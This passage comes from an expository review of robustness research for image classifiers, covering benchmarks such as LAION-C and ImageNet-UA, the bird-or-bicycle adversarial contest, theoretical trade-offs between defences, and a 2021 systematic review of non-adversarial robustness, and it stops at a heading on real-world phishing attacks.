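- *Luminance checkerboard* makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.

Each distortion has five levels, and the hardest is meant to reduce either people or a mid-sized network to guessing. To make comparison with people practical, the benchmark has only sixteen broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", so guessing scores 6.25%. It contains 131,040 images.

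The evidence that LAION-C images are less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C images is decent but indirect. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40. Models also do much worse on LAION-C, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of novelty. This is weak evidence by itself, because a distortion can be hard simply because it hides most of the picture. At the highest distortion level, for example, stickers cover about 92% of the object.

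Nineteen people took part in the comparison. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class. These are the June 2025 scores, in percent, averaged over the five levels:

| | EVA-G | EVA02-L | ViT-L, from OpenAI's CLIP | BEiT-v2-L | ResNet-50 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best human | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 67.5 | 66.8 | 57.8 | 47.7 | 19.9 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 55.2 | 47.0 |
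| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 52.4 | 28.0 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 49.8 | 44.8 | 18.8 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 68.2 | 63.2 | 20.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance | 97.2 | 93.6 | 98.6 | 70.2 | 23.4 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 55.4 | 11.8 | 21.2 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 22.4 | 43.8 | 7.0 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

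GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the two general-purpose models, are 2024 versions, so their columns are no guide to what later ones can do.

Modern models lose a lot of accuracy on LAION-C, which uses distortions they haven't met in training. A large CLIP-based network gets 99.8% of the clean sixteen-class images right, but only 57.3% of the distorted ones. People lose a lot of accuracy too, and the best models beat the best people overall. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet alone, is far behind. The newer models' gains therefore can't come only from having seen fog and blur in web-scale training data.

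People led by a wide margin in earlier studies, so this is a real change, but it's uneven. People still match or slightly beat the best models on mosaics and glitches, which require taking in the whole picture. The models' advantage comes from the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. Li and colleagues think that when stickers hide nearly all of an object, models probably recognise the class from scraps of background. That skill is impressive, but it could fail badly when a familiar object appears in an unusual place. Models and people also often make mistakes on different images. On a scale where 1 means identical mistakes and 0 means no more overlap than chance, their agreement never exceeds about 0.45.

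The "best human" column also favors people, because it uses the best participant's result for each distortion separately. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions.

It's harder to say how new the distortions are to the best models. The EVA networks were trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and Li and colleagues suggest this may help them recognize covered objects. BEiT-v2 was trained similarly and does well on stickers, but it scores only 11.8% on shapes, so hidden-patch training can't be the full explanation.

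LAION-C, like ImageNet-C, provides limited evidence about natural shifts. Li and colleagues present it as a stand-in for unexpected conditions, but its images are more artificial than those produced by any fog filter, and the 2020 study gives good reason to doubt that robustness to artificial changes carries over to new photographs. Li and colleagues compared LAION-C with other benchmarks mainly by how well it separates models from one another. It is therefore a sensitive test of whether models can handle strange pictures, but it doesn't show whether models that can will also handle images from a new hospital's scanner.

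LAION-C can easily lose its value as a test if models train on its distortions. To check that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify, Li and colleagues trained the CLIP-based network on about 336,000 other images with the same six distortions. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. They ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but because the dataset is public, the next large scrape of the web could include it.

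## Tests against attacks the defender did not train on

LAION-C scatters its stickers the same way for every model, whereas an attacker would look for the particular stickers that fool the model under test. In September 2018, two months after the critique by Gilmer and colleagues, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that would let attackers search for images that fool a particular model, with almost no limits. Goodfellow co-wrote both papers.

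### Birds and bicycles

The task in the contest is to decide whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle. Brown and colleagues wanted a task that people can do reliably for any picture and that ordinary networks already do perfectly on ordinary test images, but that nobody could solve with hand-written rules.

A defender submits a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers get the model's code and weights and may send it any image whose content is unambiguous, which the 2018 critique would call a content-constrained attack. They can retouch or rotate a photograph, or keep trying new ones until the model gets one wrong. At least three paid judges check each image. All of them must be certain that it shows one of the two objects and not the other, and the object must be real, complete, unobstructed and large in the frame.

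The model may abstain on every attack, but to enter, it must correctly classify at least 80% of a private set of clean images. After that, one confident mistake breaks the defence. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money, and attackers would win the other half.

The contest avoids Gauthier's problem of specifying which changes preserve an image's content, since judges only have to rule on the images that attackers submit. But the result is very coarse, because a model that makes one mistake in a billion images counts as broken, just like a model with no defence.

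To show how little the usual threat model covers, Brown and colleagues estimated the share of all possible images that lie within an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 16 (on the 0-to-255 scale) of some ImageNet test image. They give an upper bound of one in $10^{4494}$, though their formula gives about one in $10^{47{,}000}$. Neither number is very informative, because nearly all possible images are static, which no judge would label as a bird.

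The organisers began with a warm-up that used three fixed attacks, two that alter pixels and one that rotates and shifts the image. They warned that a defence could win the warm-up with tricks, and wrote an example that adds slight noise to each input and rounds the model's output to 0 or 1. This defeats both pixel attacks without making the model any better at recognising birds.

The leaderboard of the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* scores each model on the 80% of images where it is most confident. An undefended network trained on ImageNet got 99.2% on common corruptions and 92.2% on rotated and shifted images, but 1.6% and 4.0% on the two pixel attacks. In January 2019, a team using a variant of adversarial training called TRADES reached at least 95% on every test. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports that the team planned its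 entry for rotations, resizing and more than 17 common corruptions. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on every test.

The full contest was supposed to follow. According to a status note dated April 2020 by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the organisers were checking the winning entry and preparing to launch. The code last changed that September, according to Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a listing updated in December 2025. The contest apparently never opened, so its central question, whether any model could go 90 days without a confident mistake, was not answered.

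### Attacks kept out of training

A cheaper approach is to write a varied set of attacks and ask defenders not to train on them. Kang, Sun and colleagues did this with the ImageNet-UA benchmark in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). Their team included Tom Brown, who had led the contest paper, and Dan Hendrycks, who had worked on ImageNet-C.

The benchmark tests a model against six attacks. One is an $\ell_1$ attack, and the others change the image in ways that pixel norms describe badly:

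- *Elastic* warps the image.
- *JPEG* alters the numbers in the compressed file instead of the pixels.
- *Fog* and *Snow* draw artificial weather.
- *Gabor* covers the picture with a striped texture.

The fog and snow in ImageNet-C are random, but here gradient descent adjusts them to cause errors in the model under attack. Light snow with flakes chosen this way caused more errors than heavy random snow.

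Each attack $A$ comes in six sizes, $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_6$. Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues divide a model's accuracy by what a standard network achieves after adversarial training on that very attack. Writing $\mathrm{Acc}$ for the accuracy of model $M$ and $\mathrm{ATA}$ for the accuracy of the specially trained network, the score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

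A score of 100 means the model is as robust to an unfamiliar attack as a network trained on that attack. The overall score, mUAR, is the average over the six attacks.

On a 100-class version of ImageNet, an undefended network had an mUAR of 14.0. Adversarial training with $\ell_\infty$ attacks raised this to 42.3 at a bound of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, but the mUAR fell to 37.5 at a bound of 16 and 31.8 at 32. Over the same range, the model's score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, so testing only with those attacks would have made the defence appear to improve.

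Training with $\ell_2$ attacks did better, with an mUAR of 50.7, but lowered clean accuracy by ten points. It helped against every attack except fog, which adversarial training had already handled badly in the corruption tests. Training on both norms together took twice the computing and raised the score only to 50.9. Networks trained on one of the test attacks scored above 80 against that attack, so the attacks are not impossibly hard, but the defences don't carry over well from one attack to another.

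Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark in a 2023 revision of the paper under the same title. The revised benchmark has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Eight form the test, and defenders may use the other eleven for tuning. The new attacks include *Wood*, which overlays rings like those in a plank, and *Kaleidoscope*, which overlays coloured polygons. The new score, UA2, is plain accuracy averaged over the eight test attacks at medium strength.

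The table gives some of the results, in percent. The $\ell_\infty$ bounds are on the 0-to-255 scale, and the last column shows the test attack that each model handled worst.

| Model | Clean images | $\ell_\infty$ attack, bound of 4 | UA2 | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 (Snow) |
| ViT-base, $\ell_\infty$ training, bound of 4 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 (Kaleidoscope) |
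| ConvNeXt-base, $\ell_\infty$ training, bound of 4 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 (JPEG) |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_2$ training, bound of 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_\infty$ training, bound of 8 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 (Kaleidoscope) |

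The best model, DINOv2, was trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large, another recent network without adversarial training, gets every image wrong under the $\ell_\infty$ attack but has a higher UA2 than either hardened ResNet-50. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that robustness to unforeseen attacks differs from robustness to $\ell_p$ attacks, and that ordinary progress in computer vision has produced some of the former.

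That is fair, but the comparison understates what adversarial training does, because the newer networks differ from ResNet-50 in much more than their defences. An undefended ConvNeXt about the same size as ConvNeXt-base had a UA2 of 9.7%, so $\ell_\infty$ training more than doubled the score. Adversarial training also combines well with other methods. On a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, adding PixMix, which mixes extra patterns into training images, raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%.

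Kaufmann and colleagues also ran their attacks without the search, using random distortions. Models' scores then tracked their scores on ImageNet-C. With the search, the pattern looked more like that for $\ell_p$ attacks. DeepAugment and AugMix together had helped a ResNet-50 a lot on corrupted images, but they raised its UA2 only from 1.0% to 1.8%. Robustness to random distortions such as snow evidently gives little protection against optimized versions of them.

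### Why one defence can weaken another

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that, for some data, a model cannot combine separate defences against each type of attack.

In an example with illustrative numbers, a task has two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. One strong feature, $x_0$, equals $y$ 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak features, each equal to $0.02y$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature barely predicts $y$ on its own, but their sum has a mean of $200y$ and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches $y$ about 97.7% of the time.

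An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who may move every feature by 0.04 can shift the sum by 400. This changes the sum's average from 200 to −200, so a model that relies on the sum is right only 2.3% of the time. The same attacker can't change the sign of $x_0$, because that would require moving it by more than 1.

An $\ell_1$ attacker with a total budget of 2 can change $x_0$ from +1 to −1, but can move the sum of the weak features by only 2. A model that relies on $x_0$ therefore resists $\ell_\infty$ attacks and fails against $\ell_1$ attacks, and a model that relies on the sum does the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for these budgets, every classifier, including one that combines the two kinds of evidence, has an error rate of at least 50% averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always answering +1.

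Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that the theorem settles what is possible for real images, which are more complicated than this. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the conflict was usually milder. A network trained on several attacks at once had an error rate about 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained for each attack separately.

The exception was MNIST with $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks together. Other researchers had built separate models that resisted each of these, but the model trained on all three kept only about 50% accuracy. It had learned to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but against the other two it had learned only to mask its gradients, so it looked robust until Tramèr and Boneh used attacks that don't need gradients.

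Attackers can also combine methods, for example by adding noise at half strength to an image and rotating it half as far as the rules allow. Mixtures of noise and rotation did more damage than either alone. A model can therefore pass separate tests against noise and rotation but fail when an attacker combines weaker versions of both.

### Ignoring changes that matter

Robustness means giving the same answer when the input changes, which is a mistake if the right answer has changed too. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this fault excessive invariance and show that a large $\varepsilon$ can produce it.

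The attack started from 100 MNIST test digits. For each one, it searched for the most similar training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used that digit to alter the original just enough to change how people read it. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. Models with too much invariance still classify it as a 3.

The clearest result concerns a model with a proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel would alter its correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits within that limit and asked people to label the resulting images. The model's labels matched people's on 60% of the images made by an algorithm and 12% of those the researchers made by hand. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the model's label would stay the same, and the alterations had changed the labels people gave.

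Goodfellow's measurements show why a bound of 0.4 was too large. The closest pair of different digits he found was 0.76 apart under $\ell_\infty$, so the image halfway between them is 0.38 from each. A model that is robust around both digits at a bound of 0.4 would have to give this image two labels. A bound of 0.3 avoids that overlap, but about a quarter of the hand-made images and a fifth of the automatic ones still changed people's answers at that bound.

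Replacing the distance measure with an ideal one is as hard as solving the whole classification task. Under an ideal measure, every image of the same class as $x$ would be closer to $x$ than any image of another class, so anyone who had it could label a new picture by finding the nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues give this as a formal result, which in effect proves what Gauthier had suspected.

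They used MNIST because it was the only image dataset for which researchers had trained strongly robust models, and they expected the same problem on other datasets as defences improved. The 727 invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 in 2024 suggest this expectation was right.

### Preparing for the next attack

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, 2021) covers robustness along with problems such as monitoring models and aligning them with human aims. It calls for work beyond small $\ell_p$ perturbations, including attacks that people can plainly see and attacks whose form the defender doesn't know in advance. Hendrycks and Steinhardt had worked on ImageNet-UA, and Carlini on the bird-or-bicycle contest. The agenda therefore brought their earlier argument to a wider audience and isn't independent support for it.

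In *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) doubt that any single model will resist every attack people devise. In their earlier tests on a wide range of attacks, even the best defence kept only 3.3% accuracy under the attack that hurt it most. They propose judging defences partly by how fast they recover.

Suppose a new attack appears at time $t'$. Let $K_{\text{old}}$ be the attacks in use before then, $K_{\text{new}}$ the same set with the new attack added, and $L(M,K)$ the error rate of model $M$ under the attacks in $K$. A resilient defence meets four conditions:

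- It still handles the old attacks: $L(M_{t'},K_{\text{old}})\le\delta_k$.
- It has some protection against the new one: $L(M_{t'},K_{\text{new}})\le\delta_u$, where $\delta_u$ may be larger than $\delta_k$.
- It recovers within a short time $\Delta t$: $L(M_{t'+\Delta t},K_{\text{new}})\le\delta_k$.
- Its error on clean inputs never exceeds a fixed limit.

The defender may have to recover by learning only from the altered inputs that have already arrived. Dai and colleagues also define an easier version, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender finds out how the new attack works.

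This definition fits some real contests well. Kang and colleagues mention online advertisers, who alter their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ones. If a blocker misses some adverts for a day and then catches up, not much is lost. For a system whose first failure could kill someone, a short $\Delta t$ helps little, and the bird-or-bicycle standard of no confident mistakes is closer to what one would want. The defender also has to notice the attack before starting to recover from it. The definition is still useful because it requires a defender to state how much error is tolerable, and for how long.

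*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) addresses the smaller problem of handling $\ell_\infty$ attacks of many sizes with a single model. Ordinary adversarial training suits one size at a time. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained against attacks of size 1 reached 93.1% accuracy on clean images but only 20.5% under attacks of size 8. Training against attacks of size 8 gave 84.1% on clean images and 43.1% under attacks of that size.

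Their network takes the size of the attack as an extra input and uses it to rescale and shift the signals inside a shared network. This adds 4.6% to the parameter count. It scored 93.9% on clean images and 45.2% at size 8, and beat the separately trained networks at sizes 1, 2 and 4 as well. But on Tiny-ImageNet, the larger of their two networks scored 21.8% at size 8, while a network trained for that size scored 39.6%.

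These scores also depend on what the defender knows, because the design adapts to a stated attack size that a real attacker won't reveal. Hou and Liu report that the network still works when the stated size is wrong, but every attack in this comparison is an $\ell_\infty$ attack. The result removes much of the conflict between strong and weak versions of one attack, but it doesn't address the conflict that Tramèr and Boneh found between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$.

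### Can a fixed set of attacks stand for the rest?

ImageNet-UA, like any list of attacks, can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are not exhaustive. They compare the suite with tests of distribution shift, which can't cover every shift either.

Because of this objection, a good score cannot be treated as a guarantee, but a bad score still shows that a model is vulnerable. ConvNeXt-V2-large gets every image wrong under the JPEG attack, so it is unsafe against anyone who can use that attack, however well it does against others. For security, the lowest of the eight scores is more useful than the average because it is an upper limit on accuracy against an attacker who can choose among the attacks. By that measure, ConvNeXt-V2-large is no better than an undefended ResNet-50, and even DINOv2 gets at most 14.2%.

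The average is less reliable because it depends on which attacks the designers included. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend $\ell_2$ training over $\ell_\infty$ training because the $\ell_2$ version of ResNet-50 scored 13.9% and the $\ell_\infty$ version 10.0%. In their detailed results, the whole advantage comes from JPEG, where the $\ell_2$ version scored 39.7% and the $\ell_\infty$ version 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the $\ell_2$ version averages 10.2% and the $\ell_\infty$ version 10.4%. If the designers had put JPEG among the eleven tuning attacks, they would have had no reason to prefer $\ell_2$ training.

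The eight attacks also have much in common. Each distorts an existing test image within a fixed limit, using the model's gradients to choose the distortion. None composes a new picture or mixes two methods, as Tramèr and Boneh did. Attackers in the bird-or-bicycle contest could have done both, but the contest would have required paying the judges and persuading skilled people to keep attacking for 90 days.

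## The 2021 review of non-adversarial robustness in computer vision

In *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) reviewed research on how vision models cope with natural conditions, such as snow on a winter road. Snow in ImageNet-UA, by contrast, is adversarial because gradient descent arranges the flakes to fool one particular model. They concluded that the field had neglected robustness to natural conditions in favour of attacks, and urged researchers to understand performance on natural images before turning to attacks.

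### The search

The team, all at Johns Hopkins University, searched Compendex, a database of engineering literature, for work from January 2012 to July 2021. Their main search combined "robust" and its variants with terms for computer vision and deep learning. Many papers test a general method on images without mentioning vision in the title or abstract, so the team also searched a list of leading conferences and journals without the vision terms.

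To qualify, a study had to propose a way of making a deep network more robust, test a network on altered images, or do both. Drenkow and colleagues excluded papers that dealt only with attacks, papers on cleaning up damaged images or on faults in the training data such as wrong labels, and work without peer review. Fifty-three studies qualified.

### A causal definition

Drenkow and colleagues found no suitable definition of non-adversarial robustness in the literature, so they based one on a causal model, which describes the steps that produce an image. For a car that reads street signs, the model has these parts:

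- The *task* $t$ is reading street signs. It determines what counts as a sign and what counts as background.
- The *concept* $c$ is the thing to recognise, such as a stop sign.
- The *environment* $e$ is everything else about the scene, including the weather, the light and any object that hides the sign.
- The *sensor* $s$ records the scene and adds its own noise, blur and lens distortion.
- The *rendering* $r$ is any later processing, such as JPEG compression.

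The result is an image $x$, and the image and the task together determine the correct label $y$. Each part depends only on some of the others, so the joint probability is a product:

$$p(t,e,c,s,r,x,y)=p(t)\,p(e\mid t)\,p(c\mid t,e)\,p(s\mid c,e)\,p(r\mid s)\,p(x\mid r)\,p(y\mid t,x).$$

On this definition, non-adversarial robustness is how well a model handles images in which the environment, the sensor or the rendering takes a rare value. Snow in Florida, for example, has a probability below some small threshold $\delta$, but it comes from the same process as Florida's sunny images.

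A distribution shift changes the process itself. If the car moves to another country, the signs have different shapes and words and a different landscape behind them, so several factors in the product change.

An attacker intervenes on the image. The usual notation is $do(X=x')$, which means that the attacker replaces whatever image the process produced with an $x'$ designed to fool the model. (Someone who sticks a printed patch on a real sign intervenes on the environment instead.)

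Rare conditions hardly affect a model's average score. Suppose snow appears in 0.5% of images, and a model misreads 40% of snowy signs and 2% of the rest. Its overall error rate is $0.005\times40\%+0.995\times2\%=2.19\%$, only slightly above its rate without snow. Drenkow and colleagues therefore recommend testing on data from a deliberately altered process, in which snow is common and every type of sign still appears. If half the test images have snow, the error rate is 21%.

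That test is mathematically the same as measuring the expected loss on a shifted distribution $q$. A robustness test differs from a real shift in that the tester, rather than a change in the world, has made snow common.

### How the definition differs from common usage

Most researchers use "non-adversarial robustness" more broadly, to cover distribution shifts as well as rare conditions. Gojić and colleagues define it as maintaining performance under shifts caused by natural variation, and give a similar snow example as a case of distribution shift. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) also treats corruptions as a type of shift, and *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) treats weather and lighting the same way. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) even lists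 an "adversarial attack shift".

The narrow definition usefully makes researchers state what they take to be normal. For example, a snowy photograph is a rare event if the assumed process includes occasional snow, and a shift if it includes none. Drenkow and colleagues accept this and don't claim to have a finished theory.

But rarity is a poor measure of difficulty. Exceptionally sharp photographs are rare but cause no concern, and a model trained mostly on daytime pictures may fail at night, even though night is common. The definition also requires probabilities that researchers usually don't know. Drenkow and colleagues criticise the equal weights in benchmarks such as ImageNet-C, but they have no frequencies to replace them with.

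The assumed frequency of each corruption severity can change a score a great deal. In *RobustCLEVR*, Drenkow and Unberath (2023) tested methods that divide a picture into separate objects, using computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. One method, SPAIR, scored 73 out of 100 on clean images for how well its outlines matched the true objects. Under motion blur, it scored 47 when all severities were equally likely and 31 when they weren't. On images with altered brightness curves, it scored 25 when severities were equally likely and 31 when they weren't. A ranking of corruptions by damage therefore depends partly on the assumed frequencies.

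Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2024) moved the emphasis from rare values to causes in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*. They point out that real corruptions seldom occur alone. In dim light, a photographer can keep the shutter open longer, which blurs anything that moves; widen the aperture, which leaves less of the scene in focus; or raise the ISO setting, which adds noise. Often all three happen at once, whereas ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time.

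For a factor $V$ such as the ISO setting, they estimate how the average of a performance measure $M$ would change if every picture had been taken at setting $\tilde v$ instead of $v$:

$$\mathbb{E}[M\mid do(V=\tilde v)]-\mathbb{E}[M\mid do(V=v)].$$

A plain comparison of photographs would give the wrong answer, as an invented example shows. Half of the pictures in a collection are dark and half are bright, and lighting is the only factor that affects both the ISO setting and accuracy:

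| | Dark scenes | Bright scenes |
|---|---|---|
| High ISO | 80 pictures, 60% accuracy | 20 pictures, 88% accuracy |
| Low ISO | 20 pictures, 65% accuracy | 80 pictures, 90% accuracy |

Accuracy is 65.6% on high-ISO pictures and 85% on low-ISO ones, a gap of 19.4 points. Most of this gap arises because people raise the ISO in the dark. The difference is 5 points within dark scenes and 2 within bright ones, so the effect of the ISO setting averages 3.5 points. An engineer who saw only the 19.4-point gap might buy a less noisy camera when the model needs more pictures of dark scenes.

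The method reliably estimated the true effects from ordinary data in simulated conditions, where the team could compute those effects. It requires a diagram of what influences what. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, object that such a diagram isn't readily available for every task. This is less of a problem for cameras, whose workings engineers know well, than for, say, the reasons two hospitals' patients differ.

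### What the 53 studies contained

Drenkow and colleagues found almost no formal definitions of robustness in the studies they reviewed. One study loosely connected robustness to generalising from a single source of data, and another required a clean image and its altered copy to have similar internal representations. The most relevant definition was Hendrycks and Dietterich's average over corruptions, which is the basis of their mean corruption error.

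The research was also narrower than "natural conditions" suggests. Thirty-eight studies examined image classification, four examined object detection, and two examined dividing an image into regions. Twenty-five focused on corruptions from the sensor alone, such as noise, while seven focused on rendering and 13 combined several sources. Only nine focused on the environment, the category that includes the road sign in the snow, and these usually studied lighting or rain.

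Of the 53 studies, 31 set out to make networks robust to corruptions: 13 by varying the training images, ten by changing the network's design and eight by changing the training objective. Another 12 introduced general-purpose methods and tested their robustness, and nine only ran tests. (These add up to 52, so the review has lost a study somewhere.)

Eighteen studies included corruptions in the training data, and in ten of those the test corruptions seemed to match the training ones. Drenkow and colleagues consider this an unfair test because nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong with an image.

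Two years later, Drenkow and Unberath were more accepting of training on corrupted images, reasoning that if snow is part of the normal process, a realistic training set should contain a little of it. They found that even training on the same corruptions used in the test did not guarantee a more robust model, so the rarity of corruptions in the training data can't fully explain these failures.

The remedies only partly prevented the loss of accuracy. In 11 studies, accuracy still fell by more than 20 points under noise even with a remedy. For example, one team trained a network on noise optimized to be as harmful as possible. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by about 11 points, to 50.4%, compared with 76.1% on clean images. Another team trained a network to make its internal representations more like recordings from mouse brains. This raised accuracy at the highest noise level by 30 points,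 but it remained more than 30 points below accuracy without noise.

Drenkow and colleagues say in their abstract that natural corruption and adversarial attacks cause similar losses in performance, but in their results section they describe the losses from corruption as less severe. The evidence from ImageNet better supports the results section. An ordinary ResNet-50 has about 39% accuracy on ImageNet-C, but Kaufmann and colleagues found that its accuracy falls to zero under an $\ell_\infty$ attack with a bound of 4.

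### How much the search shows about neglect

The main evidence that non-adversarial robustness has been neglected comes from the studies the review excluded. Nearly half of them dealt only with adversarial robustness, although the search terms didn't mention attacks. Drenkow and colleagues take this as a sign of a disproportionate focus on attacks and of confusion over what "robustness" means.

The confusion weakens the evidence for the disproportion. Researchers who study attacks nearly always call their goal robustness, so a search for "robust" will find their papers. Those who study natural changes often use other words. According to Wang and colleagues, most work on changes in the input distribution falls under "domain adaptation" or "domain generalization". A paper about recognising signs in a new city might be counted as neither adversarial nor non-adversarial robustness only because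 of its vocabulary.

The search also missed relevant work on corruptions, such as AugMix, the augmentation method that Taori and colleagues tested, which the review discusses but doesn't include among the 53 studies. Excluding work without peer review probably removed papers of both kinds, in unknown proportions. Drenkow and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, including that they may have left out adversarial methods that would help under natural conditions.

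Still, only a very uneven bias would reverse this finding. The figure of nearly one-half is good evidence that vision researchers who wrote about "robustness" before mid-2021 mostly meant robustness to attacks, but weaker evidence that the field as a whole neglected natural change.

### Whether natural conditions should come first

Even a large gap in attention doesn't show which kind of robustness deserves more. Drenkow and colleagues argue that natural corruptions are more likely than attacks and just as serious. They add that researchers who pursue gains of 1–3% on clean images should care as much about losses of 10–30% on corrupted ones.

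This comparison leaves out how often the corruptions occur, and the authors define them as rare. In the street-sign example, snow raises the error rate by 38 points, but removing all of those extra errors would improve overall accuracy by only 0.19 points. A 1-point gain on clean images would prevent more errors. The argument is stronger if there are many such conditions, since twenty of them, each as common and damaging as snow, would together lower overall accuracy by 3.8 points. It is also stronger if the errors do unusual harm, as they might when a car misreads a sign on an icy road.

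But once harm counts, it has to count for attacks too. A rough way to rank conditions is to compute for each one

$$\text{expected harm}=p_k\,(e_k-e_0)\,h_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of inputs that condition $k$ affects, $e_k-e_0$ is the rise in the error rate, and $h_k$ is the average harm of an error. Suppose an attacker alters one sign image in 100,000 and always succeeds. The snow then causes about 190 times as many extra errors, so the attack matters more only if each of its errors does over 190 times as much harm.

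That could happen, because an attacker can choose the moment when a mistake is most useful or most dangerous. Attacks can also quickly become more common once somebody finds one that works, whereas a model's weakness to snow doesn't affect how often it snows. The review gives no estimates of how often attacks occur or how much harm either type of failure does, but it lists the consequences of errors among the things a proper definition of robustness should take into account.

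The call to put natural conditions first is therefore sensible for a system that nobody has much reason to attack, such as a camera that counts ripe fruit. But a filter that blocks spam images is attacked routinely, so it would make little sense to leave attacks until later. The review doesn't establish an order of priority for the whole field.

It does support a more modest call for researchers to study natural conditions directly instead of relying on progress against attacks, because adversarial training can make a model perform worse in fog.

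Xian and colleagues would set priorities separately for each task. For an assistant that writes reports on MRI scans, they suggest testing it on scans from the four biggest scanner makers and on scans with common imaging faults, and checking whether it declines to write a report when the image is too poor. They prefer such tests to searching every image within some distance of a given scan, because images found that way may never occur in practice. Their list is short enough to carry out, but it works only if somebody has anticipated the right failures.

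### What later reviews found

Later reviews give the claim of neglect mixed support. Gojić and colleagues agree that non-adversarial robustness has received significantly less attention than adversarial robustness, but they don't count papers. Wang and colleagues say that people often neglect robustness to corruptions when choosing a vision model. They also show that publications on the subject rose between 2012 and 2023, but they don't count papers on attacks for comparison. In their tests, larger models and training sets brought little improvement for the extra computing they required, which supports the 2021 review's doubts about relying on ever more data.

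The balance is different in healthcare, where accidental changes to the input, such as noise or blur, have received more attention than attacks. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, examined 274 publications and recorded 526 combinations of medical field, data, model and type of robustness. Accidental changes were the most common concern, with 142 of the 526. Attacks came up only for deep learning, where they made up 15% of 269 combinations, or about 40. Changes of hospital or patient population were a separate category. The review covers more than images, so its counts can't be compared directly with those from 2021.

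Developers can still test their models poorly even when research papers pay more attention to robustness. Xian and colleagues looked at more than 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many medical tasks. About 31% came with no robustness assessment. A third relied on consistent performance across several datasets, which is weak evidence when nobody knows how the datasets differ. Only 9.8% were tested on data from outside sites, and 5.9% on data deliberately shifted away from the training distribution.

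## The comparison of academic attacks with attacks seen in practice

Deciding whether to prepare a model for snow or for attackers requires knowing how often attacks happen and what they look like. The 2018 critique had to rely on hypothetical attackers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of real ones. Four of the six authors worked in industry.

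The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The keyword "evasion" returned two reports and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. A public database misses anything that victims don't notice or disclose, so they also asked a security company for records from a detector in daily use.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

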